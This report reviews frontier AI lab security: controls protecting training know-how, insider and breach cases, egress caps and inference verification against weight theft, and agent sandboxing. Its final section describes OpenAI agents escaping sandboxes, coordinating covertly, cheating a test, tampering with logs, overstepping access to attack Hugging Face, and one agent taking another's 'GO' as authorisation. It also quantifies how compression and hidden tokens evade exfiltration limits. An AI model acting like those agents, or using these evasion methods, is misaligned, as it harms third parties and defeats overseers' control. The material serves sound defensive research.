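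The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, which RAND considers ordinary good practice with little effect on daily work. ISL3 starts to interfere with that work, though RAND compares it to what careful defence contractors already do. Above ISL3, the experts' views differed by background. Several cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most former intelligence staff thought them essential against states. The two groups have seen different attacks, so neither view is conclusive.

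A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how. RAND gives the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how. This split makes sense if the developer expects attackers to target the weights, but less sense if its current model will soon be out of date and its methods are two years ahead.

### One training recipe, from draft to deletion

This example is invented, but its controls come mostly from ISL3. A team of eight finds a combination of settings that halves the cost of training a model. The lead researcher writes up the finding.

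The researcher first labels the recipe "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted", according to how much damage a leak would do. The company needs written criteria for these labels, because "highly restricted" becomes useless if researchers apply it to everything to be safe. The recipe then goes into a compartment with a codename that reveals nothing about its subject. The team's experiment logs and whiteboard photographs need the same label, because a competent rival could reconstruct the recipe from them.

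She saves the document in a central store, and the team refers to it by name in chat instead of quoting it. This is tedious, but every pasted paragraph creates another copy with its own list of readers. The code that carries out the recipe is also sensitive. RAND suggests keeping its parts separate and having the system assemble them only when a training job runs, then remove the assembled version.

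The store encrypts the file. At ISL3, a company can split the most important keys among several people, so that using a key requires, for example, any three of five people. At ISL4, each compartment has its own keys, so an attacker who steals the keys to one can't read the others.

Next, the company decides who can read the recipe. The store checks each person's name against the compartment's list, and checks their project, location and device. Access ends automatically after a set time. If 60 colleagues each need the recipe for two weeks during the year, an average of just over two of them have access at any moment. Without the time limit, all 60 would have access by December. Expiring access greatly reduces the number of accounts an attacker could use to read the recipe, but all 60 people will still have read it and could repeat the main points.

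It is therefore better to give people less to read. RAND illustrates this with a researcher on a data team who wants to know how a recipe's savings depend on the mix of training data:

- With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see.
- At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question.
- At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe writes the summary, and the system logs its transfer and alerts security staff because these two compartments have never exchanged anything before.
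- At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy contains a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.
- At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment. An administrator passes on her question, a security officer checks the answer, and two people deliver it on a storage device.

Most of the benefit seems to come at ISL2, because she stops receiving the recipe there. The later steps mainly protect against people who ignore the rules or have already broken into the system.

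The store logs every time somebody opens, copies or prints the document. Software compares this with each person's normal behaviour and flags a researcher who suddenly opens 300 files. The computer also checks the file's label and blocks copying to a personal cloud account. An employee can get around this by retyping the text into a new, unlabelled file. At ISL4, the operating system labels any file that a program creates from sensitive material, which stops most copying and pasting. Labelling does not prevent people from photographing the screen, so ISL4 also bans phones from the room.

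RAND also suggests canary traps at ISL4, in which each reader gets a slightly different version of the document. If one version appears outside the company, the differences show whose copy it was. This is harder with a training recipe than with a memo, because a wrong setting could ruin an expensive experiment. The company would have to alter only details that don't matter, and a leaker who paraphrased the recipe would leave those details out.

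Many document systems can create a sharing link that opens a file for anyone who has it, so forwarding one email can give access to people who aren't on the access list. A safe link works only for people on the list and stops working for each person when their access ends.

AI assistants create a similar problem. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's files may have wider access than any employee, and it could include part of the recipe in an answer to someone who isn't allowed to read it. To prevent this, the assistant should search only files that the person asking is allowed to open. Outsiders can also exploit assistants. RAND describes CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. It let attackers use hidden instructions to extract code and passwords from private projects.

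Limiting what the assistant can search doesn't help if the company has trained it on the recipe. The recipe is then in the model's weights, where no access list applies, so anyone who can use the assistant might be able to extract it. RAND wants companies to review any such training from ISL2 upwards and to keep the resulting model within the same security boundary. At ISL4, staff who work on sensitive methods can't use coding assistants that send data to outside companies.

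Two years later, a better method has replaced the recipe. Temporary copies have already expired, and the company now deletes the original and its backups. If every copy was encrypted with the same key, destroying the key makes them all unreadable. Staff shred any printouts and wipe or destroy old disks. The company should keep the access log longer than the document, in case the recipe turns up at a rival. It can't delete what its staff remember, and a recipe obsolete at one company may still be useful to another two years behind.

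### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company. During this period, he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

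In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions remained, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

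The most obvious failure was in monitoring transfers. Ding sent files from Google's network to a personal account for almost a year without being stopped, though he wasn't especially skilled. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The ISL3 controls that block transfers to personal cloud accounts are meant to stop thieves like him.

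Google may also have given too many people access. Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury didn't accept this as a defence, but if it is true, Google wasn't limiting the files to people who needed them. Infobae also reports that only 105 of about 14,000 pages contained trade secrets. When so few pages matter, monitoring software that treats every confidential page alike is likely to miss the important ones.

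Google's checks on Ding himself also failed. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that he never told the company about his Chinese businesses, and that an intern used his badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting one of the businesses. A badge reader records only the badge's location, so comparing its records with the location of Ding's logins might have exposed the trick.

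RAND uses the case to illustrate the risk from former employees, but Ding did his copying while he still worked at Google. An exit interview in his last week would have come seven months after the final upload.

### The OpenAI messaging breach

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken no information about customers or partners.

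The first failure was that someone without permission could read the forum, though the newspaper didn't explain how the hacker got in. The second was that staff discussed technical designs in a place much less protected than the models, so the attacker didn't need to get any further. The breach resembles RAND's example of the recipe in the chat channel. Moving those discussions into smaller groups, as at ISL2, would have limited what one stolen account could reveal.

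### Vetting, sensitivity levels and the second person

A company can check people before giving them access, but ordinary background checks mostly find past crimes and false claims on a CV. They are unlikely to identify a spy prepared by an intelligence service, or an honest employee who later gets into debt. RAND adds screening of new staff at ISL3 and a government clearance or equivalent at ISL5, but admits that planted spies are difficult to detect. At ISL4 it relies more on compartments, so that a spy who passes every check can steal only part of the company's know-how.

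The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to covered models and critical infrastructure. Three things become stricter as the level rises:

- Vetting starts with basic checks. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company interviews the employee and their references, and verifies what they say.
- Monitoring starts with occasional checks and ends with close observation of everything the employee does on restricted systems.
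- Obligations start with a standard confidentiality agreement. At the top, they include special procedures for people who look after the weights and restrictions that continue after they leave.

Assigning levels by access to models and infrastructure is a sensible way to avoid treating a receptionist like an engineer who can copy the weights. But a researcher without access to a covered model could still know the company's most valuable methods, and she might get a low level under this approach. A company that wants to protect know-how should also consider which compartments a person can read.

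Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest imitation of government clearance that private companies can feasibly run. They leave open whether it is strong enough. A government can check a candidate against intelligence records, which a company normally can't see. They suggest companies may need classified contracts, information from the authorities or new laws to close this gap.

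The SL5 draft requires two-person authorisation for sensitive operations on the weights. This works well for actions that happen at a particular moment, such as decrypting a file or changing an access list, because a bribed engineer has to recruit a colleague, who might report the attempt. It works less well for reading, because even if two people have to open the recipe together, either of them can later describe it to a rival without the other's help.

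RAND's other ISL4 measures include compulsory holidays and rotating duties. An administrator who secretly copies files has to hide the evidence every day, and a colleague who takes over for two weeks may notice it. Banks have long used the same method against embezzlers.

When somebody leaves, the company closes their accounts, collects their devices, and gets confirmation that they have deleted company data from personal accounts. It also reminds them what they have agreed to keep secret because, as RAND points out, former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. A researcher who has spent three years learning which experiments fail will naturally avoid them at her next job. No exit procedure can prevent this, and it would be hard to prove in court.

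### What secrecy costs the people inside

Monitoring affects far more honest people than thieves. Suppose a company has 3,000 people, three of whom are leaking secrets, and each year its software flags 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag two or three leakers and about 30 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of the resulting investigations would be mistakes. That might be acceptable if an investigation means a discreet check of download records. It is much harder to justify at ISL4, where RAND's programme combines building logs, travel, meetings and the content of messages, and requires staff with access to the most sensitive know-how to disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure.

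RAND suggests that companies could limit the most sensitive know-how at ISL5 to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared Americans. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, so this would also make hiring harder and exclude many of their best staff. It could damage security as well, because researchers who lose their access may move to a rival and take what they remember with them. A company would lose fewer people if it applied the rule only to new compartments, where nobody yet has knowledge to take away.

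Compartments also slow research, because good ideas often come from combining work on different subjects. A team might spend a month on an experiment that colleagues in another compartment already know will fail. RAND's experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures were necessary against states and very burdensome. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for a particular company, and the study didn't measure lost productivity, which could have helped settle the question.

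Most developers could reasonably use ISL2 for everything unpublished and ISL3 for the few methods that would save a rival the most time. ISL2 costs little and would have reduced the damage in the OpenAI case. ISL3 would have made Ding's uploads much harder. The case for ISL4 and ISL5 is stronger if a state is likely to target the company's methods, or if the company's lead depends on a few ideas that others are unlikely to find soon.

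Whistleblowers are the hardest group to accommodate, because the controls that identify a leaker also identify somebody who reports wrongdoing. Hidden marks in a document would reveal who gave it to a regulator, and a search of staff messages would find a conversation with a journalist. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, but describes it as a way for staff to report security concerns without fear of reprisal. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a dangerous test result has a different kind of concern, and faces a greater risk of reprisal if those managers can read the monitoring reports.

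American trade secret law grants immunity to an employee who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. But much of what worries AI researchers may be legal, and immunity in court doesn't stop an employer from finding out who spoke. A company could reduce the conflict between secrecy and reporting concerns by giving staff a channel to an outside body that its security team can't monitor, and by stating in every confidentiality agreement that staff may use it. A spy might abuse the channel, so the outside body would need its own secure storage, but that risk is smaller than the risk of leaving worried employees with no option except to leak.

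## Limiting how much data can leave

The weights of a frontier model fill a terabyte or more, while a training recipe is small enough to email. Because the weights are so large, a developer can slow their theft with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. If the cap is low enough, an attacker who has already broken into the servers still needs months to get a full copy out.

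*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) applies this idea to the servers that answer customers' requests. At the extreme, a developer might limit total uploads so tightly that an attacker in full control of those servers couldn't extract the weights, while customers could still use the model. An upload limit still works after the more common security measures, which keep attackers out or detect those who get in, have failed.

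The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on a cap on outgoing data as the backstop around each weight enclave. The draft assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and requires other controls when it isn't. The assumption fails for small models, since a ten-gigabyte model would pass through a one-megabit-per-second connection in 22 hours. It also fails when researchers need to send out terabytes of raw results, or when a service produces video.

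### How long a theft takes

The shortest possible time to remove a model is:

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ (compression factor × cap in bits per second)

The compression factor is how many times smaller a thief can make the file and still recover a useful model from it. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so with no compression and a cap of one megabit per second:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

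If the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, the time falls to about six days. Other caps give very different results for the same model:

| Cap per second | No compression | 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 6 days |
| 100 kilobits | 2.5 years | 58 days |
| 10 kilobits | 25 years | 1.6 years |

These are minimum times because they assume the thief has the whole connection, with no honest traffic on it.

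A developer can also use the formula in reverse, choosing how long a theft should take and calculating the cap. A cap of about 16 kilobits per second, less than a third of the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem, would make stealing a one-terabyte model take a year even with 16-fold compression. The delay needed depends on how quickly the weights lose their value. If open-weight models catch up in about four months, less than a year may be enough for an ordinary model. Thiergart and colleagues leave the figure to the developer, which sets it according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

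### What a public service has to send

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data users of an AI service receive. For text, it assumes ten pages per person per day. With 100 million users, that comes to three terabytes a day, or an average of 278 megabits per second. A connection of that speed could carry a one-terabyte model in eight hours.

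Their estimates also show how many people a cap of one megabit per second could serve, if demand were spread evenly over the day:

| What each user receives in a day | Data per user | Users served |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 360,000 |
| The same text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 7,100 |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 360 |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 9 |

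A one-megabit cap could therefore work for a company's own staff or a limited group of customers who only need text, but not for a mass-market product. A comment on Greenblatt's post said it was reasonably likely that an AI company's most capable model sends out about as much data in normal commercial use as its weights contain, and called this a core assumption of the method. That would leave little margin, because a thief who compresses the weights needs only a fraction of that traffic.

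Brown and colleagues suggest that a developer can gain some margin by putting the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech, and limiting transfers between them. The tight cap then has to allow only for the language model's text, not for bulky media files.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

Companies already compress their models by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which makes them cheaper to run. These compressed models have to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues therefore tested how much smaller the weights could become if the model only had to work after the repair.

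Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to three different sizes and then trained each copy on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing earns about 25%:

| Version | Bits per parameter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 56.5% |
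| Light compression | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| Medium compression | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| Heavy compression | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Leading conventional method | 1.15 | 23.5% |

A model with random weights scored only 25.6% after the same repair training, so the compressed weights must have preserved most of the ability.

The medium setting may lose more than Brown and colleagues suggest when they describe it as 16-fold compression with little loss. The exam score fell by only 1.6 points, but the model became worse at predicting ordinary web text, giving the correct next token about a third less probability on average. A larger, seven-billion-parameter model dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter. It had only a twentieth of the repair training, which may explain some of the difference.

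The researchers also suggest that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters might compress 160-fold. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't fully test what the model could still do. In one family of models, the larger ones compressed better. That is a bad sign for frontier developers, but none of the tests used a frontier model.

The 16-fold figure also assumes that the model starts at 16 bits per parameter. A one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters uses only eight, so reducing it to 1.15 bits compresses it about sevenfold. At one megabit per second, stealing it would take 13 days instead of six. A developer would do better to base its cap on the number of parameters than on file size, because the size of the compressed model depends on the number of parameters, whatever format the developer uses.

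Compression also makes a thief more likely to finish before anyone notices. Brown and colleagues modelled an attack on a system roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. The attacker controls 0.2% of 100 million accounts, can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive, and faces a 0.1% chance of detection each day. Under these assumptions, stealing the model through a text service would take 16 years, with about a one in 400 chance of finishing undetected. With 32-fold compression, it would take 188 days, and the chance would rise to 83%. If each user also received one image a day, compression would cut the time from 118 days to four.

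This calculation is useful for comparing services but not for predicting thefts. The 32-fold figure means half a bit per parameter, and the small model lost eight points with slightly more bits than that. The calculation also uses a guess for the chance of detection, which stays the same however much data the attacker takes.

The researchers also tried to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Extra training made a model 3–10% harder to compress, which would add about half a day at most to a six-day theft. They also studied rearranging the weights at intervals, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. They could easily reverse this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder. Neither defence comes close to offsetting 16-fold compression, so protection still depends mainly on the cap itself.

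### Checking that answers are genuine

A cap limits how much data leaves but not what it contains, so an attacker who controls a model's server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes using another language model to flag answers to which it assigns a very low probability. This stops crude attempts, but a skilled attacker can evade the filter by keeping the text natural.

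Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a stricter check. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, request and seed, an honest server should almost always produce the same answer. The check has four steps:

1. A gateway records every request, answer and seed.
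2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the records and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. Software estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token.
4. Security staff investigate if there are too many unlikely tokens.

Even honest servers don't match perfectly, because rounding in their calculations can vary with how many requests a chip is handling at once. In the experiments, this left more than one possible token in about 2% of positions. If each of these positions allowed two choices, an attacker could send one hidden bit every 50 tokens. An attacker who could freely choose every token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could send almost 17 bits per token.

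Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. The first scoring method gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score, so they added a check on whether each token was among the model's most likely choices.

The researchers counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position and calculated the most information anyone could send by choosing among them, rather than guessing how an attacker would hide data. For the largest model, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, a service sends out a terabyte a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

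Compression makes this protection much weaker. If the thief can shrink the weights 16-fold, the theft takes 12 or 13 days instead of 200. Checking works much better when combined with a cap on the connection's speed. At one megabit per second, a 200-fold slowdown from checking would extend the theft of a compressed model from six days to more than three years, provided that only checked answers can leave through the connection.

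Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as below 1% in their abstract but 0.01% in their list of contributions. A rate of 1% would produce an average of five false alarms per 500-token answer, while 0.01% would produce one in every 20 such answers. Staff couldn't investigate every flagged token at either rate, so they would have to add up the scores for each account or machine. The best way to do so depends on how an attacker spreads the hidden data.

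The amount of computation required looks manageable. The verification server already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, which is typically three to ten times as efficient as generating them one by one. It also needs to check only a small sample of messages. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, checking 460 at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and checking 12,460 gives the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte a day in two-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day, so the larger sample is about one in 40,000 of a day's messages.

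It is harder to make sure that the attacker can't interfere with the check. The log must include every answer, and nobody on the compromised server can be allowed to choose the seeds or predict the sample. The verification server therefore needs its own protection, and a developer could keep it largely disconnected from other systems. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to approve. Some versions accept several possible tokens, which could let an attacker hide more data.

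### Shrinking the honest traffic

A developer can set a lower cap on outgoing data if the answers it sends to customers take up less space. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to shrink those answers, using models that include Anthropic's small Haiku and large Opus.

In the simplest method, the sender and receiver run identical copies of a small language model that predicts each token. Predictable tokens then need very few bits, and the receiver can recover the exact text. On real chat conversations, this reduced answers to 18% of their original size, compared with 77% for gzip, a standard compression program. Add-ons trained on particular topics reduced that to 9%, or 10% when software chose the add-on from the prompt alone. At 10%, a one-megabit cap could serve about 3.6 million text users instead of 360,000 without compression.

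Another method is to have the model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced answers to 3.4–3.9% of their original size. Customers would lose some of the explanation, which may matter more to a student than to a program that only uses the result.

In the third method, Haiku tries to solve a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku uses the answers to revise its solution. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because a copy of Haiku on the protected side can produce the same ones. Only ten bits leave, compared with thousands for a full answer from Opus.

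The table shows how many problems Haiku corrected, out of those that it had got wrong and Opus could solve. In the middle column, Haiku answered its own questions:

| Benchmark | Haiku answers | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Very difficult exam questions (HLE) | 6.5% | 7.9% |

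Across all eight benchmarks, Haiku corrected 23–72% of these problems on the easier tests and 7–38% on the harder ones. The 72% figure is based on only 12 problems. In the comparison, most of the improvement came from Haiku rechecking its own work, and often very little came from the ten bits.

For now, ten bits are a poor substitute for access to the larger model. Opus had the correct solution when it answered, which it wouldn't have in normal use. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains, and nobody tried the method on open-ended work such as writing or advice.

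When Opus also wrote the questions, the share of corrected answers rose to 51.5% for programming problems and 13.1% for very difficult exam questions. Small models that learn to ask better questions could therefore make the method more useful.

Rinberg and colleagues propose a layered system in which the most capable model has the tightest cap on outgoing data. It sends only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which then writes to the customer. A cap of 16 kilobits per second would allow about 1,600 sets of ten answers every second. This protects the stronger model, but it helps overall only if losing the weaker one would do much less harm.

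Exact compression looks more practical today, but it requires the two copies of the small model to make identical predictions. The rounding differences that complicate verification can also cause a mismatch that makes the rest of a message unreadable.

### Where the cap sits and how hardware enforces it

A cap has to cover every network route out of the weight enclave, the area that holds the weights. The SL5 draft places the cap at the enclave's boundary and applies it only to outgoing data, so new programs and training data can still enter quickly.

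The draft also requires that hardware enforce the limit, because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can change a software limit. A developer could send all outgoing traffic through a line that is physically too slow to carry the weights in a useful time. To raise the limit, the attacker would then have to enter the building and replace the equipment.

A permanent limit is inconvenient, so staff will want exceptions. But if a developer raised the cap to one gigabit per second for a single day, almost 11 terabytes could leave. A developer can avoid such exceptions by following the SL5 draft's rule that larger transfers go on encrypted drives.

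Besides analysing data inside the enclave and sending out only a summary, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, which is often much longer than the answer itself. They also recommend tracking bandwidth use. If the approved work should have sent out two gigabytes but three have left, staff have a reason to investigate even if the total is below the cap.

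Anthropic said in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the secure systems that hold its model weights. It called these limits on outgoing data more experimental than its other new measures. To set them up, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to intruders.

Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that removing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems significantly, but it didn't claim that they could already stop a theft. Unusual traffic would alert security systems, which could then block it. This goal is weaker than that of the SL5 draft, whose cap is supposed to work even if nobody notices the theft. Anthropic's description gave no figure for the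 cap, so outsiders can't calculate how much it would delay a theft. The company also saw the limits as preparation for moving its weights to air-gapped networks, if that became necessary.

### Slow thefts, several exits and stolen drives

A patient attacker can stay under a cap on outgoing data for months. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can react, those that last days or weeks and give staff time to intervene, and those so slow that the model may be out of date by the end. A good cap prevents the fastest thefts and gives attackers little reason to attempt the slow ones.

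A slower theft also gives staff more chances to notice it. If they have a 1% chance of noticing it each day, they have about a 61% chance of catching it within 93 days, but only a 6% chance within six days. Compression therefore helps the attacker avoid detection as well as finish sooner.

Small leaks add up quickly on a popular service. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagined a 0.64-terabyte model that leaked 128 bytes in each user session. At ten million sessions a month, the theft would take 550 months. At a billion sessions a month, it would take 5.5 months, or about ten days if the thief could compress the weights 16-fold. The developer therefore needs a limit for the whole service as well as for each conversation.

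A stricter measure would limit the total amount of data that leaves during the model's lifetime. A one-terabyte model compressed 16-fold takes up 62.5 gigabytes. If less than that ever leaves, nobody can have taken a full copy over the network at that level of compression, however slowly they copied it. Sending ten pages of text a day to each of 360,000 people would use up this allowance in six days, so a lifetime limit suits a model that only a few people use.

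Separate caps don't protect a model if an attacker can use several exits at once. Ten enclaves that hold copies of the same model, each capped at one megabit per second, could together leak a terabyte in nine days instead of 93. Rinberg and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights, which would take 13 minutes under the same cap per server. The developer therefore has to set one total for every site that holds the model and divide it among them, so each extra copy leaves less bandwidth for the others.

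Network limits don't stop someone from taking data out on a portable drive. Carrying a terabyte out of the building in five minutes moves data at an average of 27 gigabits per second, 27,000 times the one-megabit-per-second cap. Anthropic's report lists stolen devices and the coercion of employees among the attacks considered.

A strict cap can even increase this risk, because staff then have to move large amounts of data on drives instead of over the network. The developer should record every drive, send the decryption keys separately and search people at the exit. It should also improve physical security whenever it lowers the cap, because a thief who can't use the network has more reason to bribe someone who handles the drives.

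## Keeping models under test inside their environment

A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a model's weights by months but does very little to stop the model from attacking somebody else's computer. The commands for a break-in might total ten kilobytes, which a one-megabit-per-second connection can send in less than a tenth of a second. Models that can use tools therefore need another kind of barrier during training and testing.

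An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running code, reading the result and choosing the next step. A bad command run on an ordinary company server could delete files or reach other systems, so developers run the agent's code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from everything else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation.

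Containing an agent differs from keeping hackers out because the agent starts inside, with computing power, software and often a password, all of which it needs for its task. In a cybersecurity test, the developer also wants the agent to attack targets, and usually switches off the filters that would block a customer from doing the same. But the developer can read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and stop the model at any time, advantages it doesn't have against a foreign intelligence service.

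An agent can also get out of its environment without any hostile aim. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files stored online, in a sandbox with no internet access. The agent persisted and eventually tried to fetch the files by misusing one of the few services it could reach, according to OpenAI's technical report. Reinforcement learning can encourage this behaviour because, unless the grader notices, a right answer reached by forbidden means gets the same score as one reached by permitted means.

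### The layers of a sandbox

To find out whether a model can break into a company's web server, testers can build a server for a fictional company inside the sandbox and hide a secret phrase on it. The model passes if it finds the phrase.

**Network isolation** removes every connection between the sandbox and the outside, so the agent can attack only the machines that testers put inside the sandbox. A single forgotten connection defeats it, such as one that an engineer opened to install software and never closed. Testers can easily check for this before each test by having an ordinary program try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.

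Many tasks need outside software, so developers often use a **list of permitted addresses** and block everything else. This lets the agent install what it needs without contacting other sites. But if the list includes an internal server that downloads software from the internet, and the agent can make that server download anything, the agent can in effect reach the entire internet.

**Simulated services** stand in for email providers, shops and software registries, so nothing the agent sends reaches a real person. But if a fictional company in the test has the same web address as a real one and somebody has left an internet connection open, the agent may attack the real company.

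**Short-lived credentials** are passwords or digital keys that expire when the test ends, so an agent can't save one and use it later. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, recommends that any task an agent delegates inherit the same limits. A common shortcut is to give every sandbox the same key. Staff then can't tell which agent used it, and can't cancel it for one agent without interrupting the others.

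**Resource caps** limit the time and computing power of each run, so an agent can't keep trying forever. They are less effective when runs can share information. If 1,000 agents have an hour each and can leave notes for one another, they can put 1,000 hours into the same problem without any of them exceeding its cap.

**Logging** records what the agent did, so that staff or monitoring software can detect problems and investigate them later. It fails if the agent can edit the log, or if nobody has turned on monitoring for that type of run.

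**Human approval** is for steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing a file. The software that carries out the step has to check for the approval itself, because an agent may accept permission from a web page or another agent. There can also be too many requests to review carefully. If each of 10,000 runs produces five approval requests, and each takes one minute to review, the reviews take 833 hours, and tired reviewers will start approving everything.

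An **emergency stop** limits the damage when the other layers fail. Tsipursky points out that stopping the visible program does little if a queued change or a delegated task can still run. He suggests drills in which staff withdraw permission halfway through a set of harmless changes, then check independently whether anything continued.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents got around most of these layers between May and July 2026, before and during their attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Their way out was a server that OpenAI ran inside its research network so that agents could install software without contacting the internet themselves. OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

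| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the software server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the activity, but they decide not to stop the test |
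| 5 July | OpenAI takes the server offline after an outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A further alert at OpenAI leads to a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

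The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, saw limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, there were 198 of its 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader also checked the method, although OpenAI's version of the grader didn't.

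OpenAI let METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents, all in supposedly separate sandboxes, used the message board from 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked for the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. These findings support OpenAI's account of the agents' goals, but six days is a short time to study so much activity, and OpenAI chose which dates counted as part of the incident.

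Several controls failed together. The software server had unknown flaws and was the only service connecting all the sandboxes to each other and, indirectly, to the internet. OpenAI had given the agents a shared password for it, so they could exchange notes there without exploiting any flaw. Approval also failed. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated another agent's "GO" on the message board as authorisation.

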